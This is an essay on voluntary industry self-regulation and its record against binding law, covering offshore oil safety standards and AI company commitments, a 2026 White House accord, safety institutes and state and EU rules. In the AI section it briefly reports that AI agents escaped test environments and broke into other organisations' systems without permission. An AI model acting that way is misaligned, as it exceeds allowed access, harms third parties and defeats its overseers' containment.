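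Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. A voluntary program may therefore do least for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. This conclusion fits the chemical industry's Responsible Care less well than it fits INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, which had a strong federal regulator behind it. But regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch, so some of the apparent effect of inspections could reflect other differences between the facilities.

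### Do promises reduce support for regulation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programs. The Audubon conservation group helped them reach the activists. The study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, which surveys people in local government, so the participants were probably more like town council members than members of Congress.

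Relatively modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This matters after a disaster, when trade associations often make pledges for all their members. The result for activists is the most worrying, because legislators may never take up a bill if the people who usually demand one lose interest.

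Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) later had trouble reproducing the result among the public. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, they ran two experiments with a total of more than 2,800 participants, recruited to be representative of the US population. They used real corporate promises and the kinds of laws that legislators were debating.

In the first experiment, on plastic waste, some participants read about Coca-Cola's voluntary efforts and others did not. The researchers also told each participant that the company supported a proposed bottle deposit law, that it opposed the law, or nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has supported such laws in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers did not have to lie. Reading about the voluntary efforts had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. It improved participants' view of the company's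 morals and credibility, but it did not make the company's position on the law more persuasive.

For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because they expected opinions on this subject to be easier to change. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on the same issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, along with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They also read arguments against regulation, so that anyone who wanted to oppose it had a respectable reason.

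Support for regulation went up slightly when participants read about Walmart's efforts, by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people and about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after. The researchers found signs of two opposing effects. Participants who read about these efforts thought Walmart was less likely to fight a law, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But the participants who read about them also thought someone was already fixing the problem, and that belief went with less support.

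Walmart is only one company, so this result does not contradict the finding about industries that act together. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the whole-industry test. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant drop. Each participant answered the question more than once, so a wish to look consistent may have hidden part of the effect. But in the Walmart test, comparing each participant's answers showed a larger change than the other method did, so this probably doesn't explain the small result.

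Kim and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on activists and officials, so their results do not overturn those findings. The best reading of the two papers is that an industry's promises have little effect on ordinary voters but may have more effect on the people who campaign for laws or write them.

The public's view of self-regulation also depends on what critics say about it. In an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, Dennis Kolcava, a researcher at ETH Zurich, found that accusing companies of greenwashing, or making themselves look greener than they are, made people think self-regulation was less effective. Critics can easily accuse companies that break their promises, as the railroads did on close call reporting.

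Surveys can't show how a pledge affects a legislature. A participant reads about the pledge for a minute or two and gives an opinion that has no consequences for them. A committee chair has to decide whether to use scarce time on a bill, and may hear about the pledge repeatedly from lobbyists. If the pledge gives two or three undecided members a respectable reason to vote no, it could defeat a bill without any change in public opinion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or lead activists to campaign for changes at particular companies rather than for new rules.

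### How a voluntary offshore standard became a rule

Voluntary standards can also make a law easier to pass. Companies try out a practice, find its faults and train people to use it. Legislators can then see that it works, and companies that already follow it have less to lose if it becomes compulsory. In the example above, an industry that had already done most of what the law required would face a cost of less than $100 million, so it would have less reason to oppose the law.

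The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 75, on offshore safety management, became a federal rule after 17 years as a voluntary standard. The idea behind it came partly from outside the industry. In 1990 an expert panel, the Marine Board, found that detailed federal rules had given offshore companies a "compliance mentality", meaning that they followed the rules without looking for other dangers. According to the safety bureau's *Historical Information*, the board recommended a more systematic approach and the regulator agreed.

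The institute wrote the standard after asking the regulator in 1991 to hold off. The first edition left out an important element of safety management and did not cover drilling rigs, according to the presidential commission's findings as quoted by Oil Change International. The institute revised the standard in 1998 to cover contractors and mobile drilling units more fully. For more than a decade, the regulator promoted it through workshops, seminars and letters but did not require anyone to follow it.

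At first this seemed to work. In 1998, companies responsible for 98 per cent of offshore production said they had a safety management program. By 2006 the figure had fallen to about 60 per cent, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the interim regulator's final rule. In 2009 only 54 per cent of operators had a program, and some of those had adopted only part of the standard. This figure counts operators instead of production, so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

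The regulator proposed a compulsory rule in June 2009, based on four parts of the standard. Most commenters said that safety management should remain voluntary. Many argued that the regulator should withdraw the proposal because, as recently as 2003, it had judged that the voluntary program was performing well.

A week after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the institute denied that the industry had tried to stop new safety rules. Writing for the institute in *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, Van Ryan (2010) said it supported "an effective safety and environmental management system" but worried that the proposed regulations would work against safety. The concern had some basis, because trade groups had complained that companies would have to rewrite existing programs. But the institute had also asked for the standard to stay voluntary, a much broader objection than one to how the rule was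 drafted.

BOEMRE published the final rule less than six months after the explosion. The rule covered the whole standard and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. BOEMRE estimated that the most active operators would have no start-up costs, because all of them already had a program. A moderately active company starting from nothing would pay about $365,000 and a small one about $147,000. These are small sums for an offshore oil company, and they would probably have been higher if no company had already tried such a program.

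The standard helped the regulator act quickly, as did the proposal the regulator had already published and collected comments on. The regulator also needed a disaster to overcome the industry's objections. The standard forestalled a rule in the 1990s but made one easier to write in 2010. The delay may have had little to do with the Deepwater Horizon disaster, since BP was a major operator and presumably already had a safety management program. It mattered more for people working for companies that had never adopted one.

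### How to tell forestalling from preparation

The best evidence of forestalling is a record of an industry asking the government to hold off because of its voluntary program. The institute's 1991 request is a clear example. Researchers rarely have such direct evidence, partly because companies can make the same argument in private meetings.

An industry's reaction to a proposal to make its own standard compulsory can also indicate how committed it is to that standard. Companies that follow the standard should have little to fear from such a rule, and might welcome one that imposed the same costs on their competitors. If they oppose it, they may want to remain free to abandon the standard. They may also fairly object to the paperwork, so it helps to check whether they would accept a simpler version.

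Researchers can also check what happens when the threat of a law recedes. Companies that adopted a practice mainly to avoid a rule should then be more likely to drop it than companies that adopted it because it worked. The fall from 98 to 60 per cent between 1998 and 2006 looks more like companies dropping a practice they had adopted to avoid a rule, though some of it could have come from production moving to smaller companies that had never had a program.

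To measure the effect on legislation, researchers would need to compare similar states or countries where legislators were equally interested in a law but only some industries made a pledge. They would also need to track the results for a long time. The offshore standard was still a voluntary program in 2005 but had become a rule by 2011, so a study that stopped in 2005 would have missed the change.

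## Artificial intelligence: pledges, a renamed institute and blocked bills

Congress has not passed a law imposing safety duties on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump each got voluntary promises from the companies instead. The Commerce Department set up an institute to test models and has since renamed it twice. House leaders appointed a task force, whose report the Speaker now calls obsolete. California, New York and the European Union have passed binding rules that now also restrain American AI companies.

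### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and to share information about risks with the government and each other. They also promised to guard their models against theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, help people identify AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to study risks to society and to use AI on large problems such as climate change.

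The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The voluntary commitments outlasted the binding order, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

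A year after the pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but their programs excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

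### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed it had kept that promise, and zero otherwise.

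The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
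| Not members | 10 | 41% |

Four of the largest developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body, in July 2023. Its members had the six highest scores. The technical advice on safety that the forum publishes may have helped, but the White House had also designed the commitments for these companies. Some of the other companies mostly built products on models that others had trained, so a promise to protect a powerful new model meant little for them.

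Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies got zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21 per cent.)

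### What company documents can't show

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

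A high score doesn't prove much either, because the companies decide what to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. Outsiders also can't tell from a company's documents whether it tested a model carefully. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

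Eight companies automatically satisfied the four indicators on identifying AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that generate either. This added 13 percentage points to each of their scores. Every company also got a point for reporting what its models could do, which it already had a commercial reason to advertise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have changed because of it.

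The commitments were also vague. The two people who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, partly because the wording could be read in different ways. For example, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy". The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same problem.

OpenAI, the company with the highest score, later had the best-known safety incident. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security warnings months earlier. The scores still have some use, since companies with more capable models have more ways to cause an incident. But a reader of OpenAI's published policies at the end of 2024 would have learned little about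 whether its managers would listen to such warnings.

### The accord of September 2026

Other companies made similar disclosures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. In August 2026 the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the rules private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

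On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a two-page public agreement, which Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the same document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

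The six companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems
2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
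4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The agreement is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). More than 30 people sat around the table at the White House, but Microsoft, which develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

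The accord has no penalties, and no public authority enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding". Its last paragraph leaves open later turning the steps into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had basically agreed to "grading each other's homework". Some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

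The four layers closely resemble how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The AI companies copied these checks without the legal requirements and public oversight that accompany them in accounting. The law requires American companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited. In 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress also created a board that inspects the auditors and can punish them.

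This could hurt good auditors as well as the public. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules on audits under the accord, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly. A thorough audit of a frontier model would presumably take longer, cost more and find more embarrassing problems than a superficial one. A company that chooses its own auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if nobody has defined an adequate one.

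### Monitoring the accord

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Within a week he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, a post that Congress created on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

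They are senior enough to get a chief executive's attention, but they have demanding jobs in an administration that wants AI to develop quickly. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were carrying out the accord. Published accounts of the four layers mention no deadline for the first audit or the first board committee, and no duty to publish the results, so a company could skip its audit without the public finding out.

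Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can decide for themselves how much oversight they get (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). But the accord's provision on outside auditors is more specific than the 2023 commitments, and it is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "advanced AI safety research". A reporter or a congressional committee could ask all six signatories for the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the names of the directors on the committee, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

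### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023. The institute developed tests and guidance, but it could not order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to their models. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sharing non-public information with the government for only these two of the 16 companies.

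In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems and to help American companies resist burdensome regulation abroad. The center still depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

The second renaming followed an executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the change of name gave it no new powers.

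Changes in the center's leadership and public reporting probably matter more than either of its names. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

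Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news site, on a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited about six months earlier to help manage the center.

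Critics worry the White House could suppress or soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. A safety official at the old offshore drilling regulator had little access to political leaders until the agency was split, so access has some value. But CAISSI can't fine anyone or stop a release, and its main influence over companies comes from what it tells the public and other officials. If it stops publishing its findings, the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts of their tests.

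In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the institute by statute, but the full Senate never voted on it. A commerce secretary could therefore change the institute's name and purpose without asking Congress, just as two interior secretaries could split and then recombine the offshore regulator. A statute would not have guaranteed a larger budget, since Congress decides on funding separately.

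### The British institute

Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary said it would focus on serious threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics saw this as a concession to the Trump administration. The institute's scope is now narrower, but it has continued to study the most dangerous abilities of frontier models and to publish research.

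CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, though the largest AI companies are American. Judging by funding, publications and stable management, Britain's commitment to safety has held up much better. Those measures are better evidence than the institutes' names, which were similar until both changed within four months of each other. The name changes alone might suggest that both governments had lost interest in safety. But the British institute was also set up without a statute, so a future government could cut it back just as easily.

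### Commissions and a task force

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. While still working on their final report of March 2021, the commissioners sent Congress proposals, often with draft legislation, and several became part of the annual defense authorization acts. One of these proposals created a steering committee on emerging technology in the Pentagon.

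That took advantage of the legislative calendar, because Congress passes a defense authorization act every year. Supporters of the Railway Safety Act have also tried to attach their proposals to a must-pass bill, with less success so far. But the commissioners mostly advised the government on organizing itself, hiring experts and spending more on research, so few powerful companies had a reason to object. By Jordan Tama's measure of adopted recommendations, the commission did fairly well for one that did not follow a disaster. Its success is weak evidence that Congress would accept a proposal to restrict AI companies.

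Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 24 legislators, half from each party, to the House task force in February 2024. That December they issued a report with 89 recommendations. They favored dealing with AI gradually, mainly through the agencies that already regulate particular industries. On the day of the accord, Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the report's principles and legislative solutions. He also called consensus "elusive".

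Johnson had a point about the pace of change. In December 2024 few legislators were thinking about AI agents that hack other companies during tests. An inquiry that takes five years, like Britain's on Covid-19, could finish after several generations of models had been replaced. But some of the task force's subjects are still current, such as whether federal law should override state law on AI. If the report did go out of date in 21 months, that is partly because Congress did so little with it.

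California handled a similar problem faster. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked a group of academic experts to advise on what to do instead. Supporters of the bill could reasonably have suspected at the time that he was trying to bury the issue. The experts reported in June 2025, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower law based partly on their advice.

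Trump has since asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. If earlier commissions are any guide, the report's effect will depend less on its quality than on whether anyone then in power wants to use it.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected to it. Cruz generally argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies and help China, and in 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hindered them.

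If such a board could only investigate, like the National Transportation Safety Board, it could establish what happened in an incident such as OpenAI's without relying on the company's account, but companies could ignore its advice. Railroad regulators still do not require the bearing detectors that investigators recommended after the East Palestine derailment. A board that could set standards and impose penalties would be a regulator, and companies would have a stronger reason to oppose it.

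Congress has also refused to stop the states from legislating. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to discourage states from enforcing AI laws for years. Republicans have since tried other ways to override state laws.

Several proposals for a federal framework appeared in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan the same week. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan included "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the federal testing center. A large developer may sincerely want better rules and also prefer one federal law to many state ones. A federal law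 that matched California's would preserve its protections, but one that overrode state laws and added little would weaken them.

The prospects for a federal law improved only slightly when the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January, so he will no longer control the committee's agenda. Warner will probably have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress. Supporters will then need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump still opposes federal safety legislation. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A narrower bill, such as one establishing the testing center by statute, may have a better chance than one that creates a regulator.

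### Binding rules in California, New York and Europe

American AI companies already have legal duties, mostly from outside Washington:

| | Main duties for developers of frontier models | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
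| New York | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union | Test for and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | September 2026 | None |

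*The strictest duties apply only to the largest developers or the most powerful models.*

California turned part of the voluntary system into law. Several companies had already written safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Large developers must now publish a framework, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't follow theirs. The offshore industry's safety management standard became a federal rule in a similar way. Companies still write their own frameworks, though, so a company can comply easily if it sets modest targets.

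The accord goes further in one respect than California's law, which does not require an outside audit. Legislators will find it easier to require audits of other companies if the six signatories carry out useful ones, and will at least know that the promise was not enough if they don't.

A $1 million fine would mean little to a company with billions in revenue. The European maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. European officials have only recently gained the power to impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models, so it is too early to say how willing they will be to use it. The European Union also relies partly on a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies an accepted way, though not the only one, to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

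In September 2026, more than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, declared that developers should have to test their most advanced models and let independent reviewers examine them, according to AFP. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act under consumer protection law that predates AI and prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised independent audits and never arranged them might face a claim that it had misled its customers, so the accord could have some legal force even though nobody can enforce it directly. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents including those on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios later reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.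 When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission.

Courts may also make AI companies pay for harm. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the hacking incident. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't avoid liability by saying its system acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in September that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such lawsuits could make companies more careful, but they begin after the damage is done, and a ruling on one incident may take years.

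### Arguments for and against relying on voluntary rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can be adopted quickly, and they are also easier to replace than laws if they turn out to be bad. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal had barely covered. The Biden White House got the first seven companies to sign voluntary commitments within about eight months of ChatGPT's release.

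Companies know more about their models than officials do. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. This gap in knowledge is as much a reason to give CAISSI more staff and money as it is to trust the companies, though a government without expertise could write harmful rules. The administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, as Vance said at the launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

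Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The French lawyer Eric Barbry doubted that self-regulation would solve the problem, but told AFP that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while demands for regulation are growing.

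According to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), however, the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The nuclear operators' institute, which some people propose as a model for AI, was backed by insurers and a regulator that could close a plant. An AI company that fails its audit under the accord risks embarrassment if the result leaks, and possibly a lawsuit, but no federal safety agency can make it withdraw the model.

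Competition makes this worse because AI companies, unlike the nuclear utilities, are racing to release better models to the same customers. A company can hold back without a law, as OpenAI did on September 28, the day before the accord, when it halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. But each delay gives its rivals time to win customers, and some of them have signed nothing. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, which one company can't achieve alone. A binding rule would let a cautious company wait without losing customers to less cautious rivals, at least those bound by the same rule.
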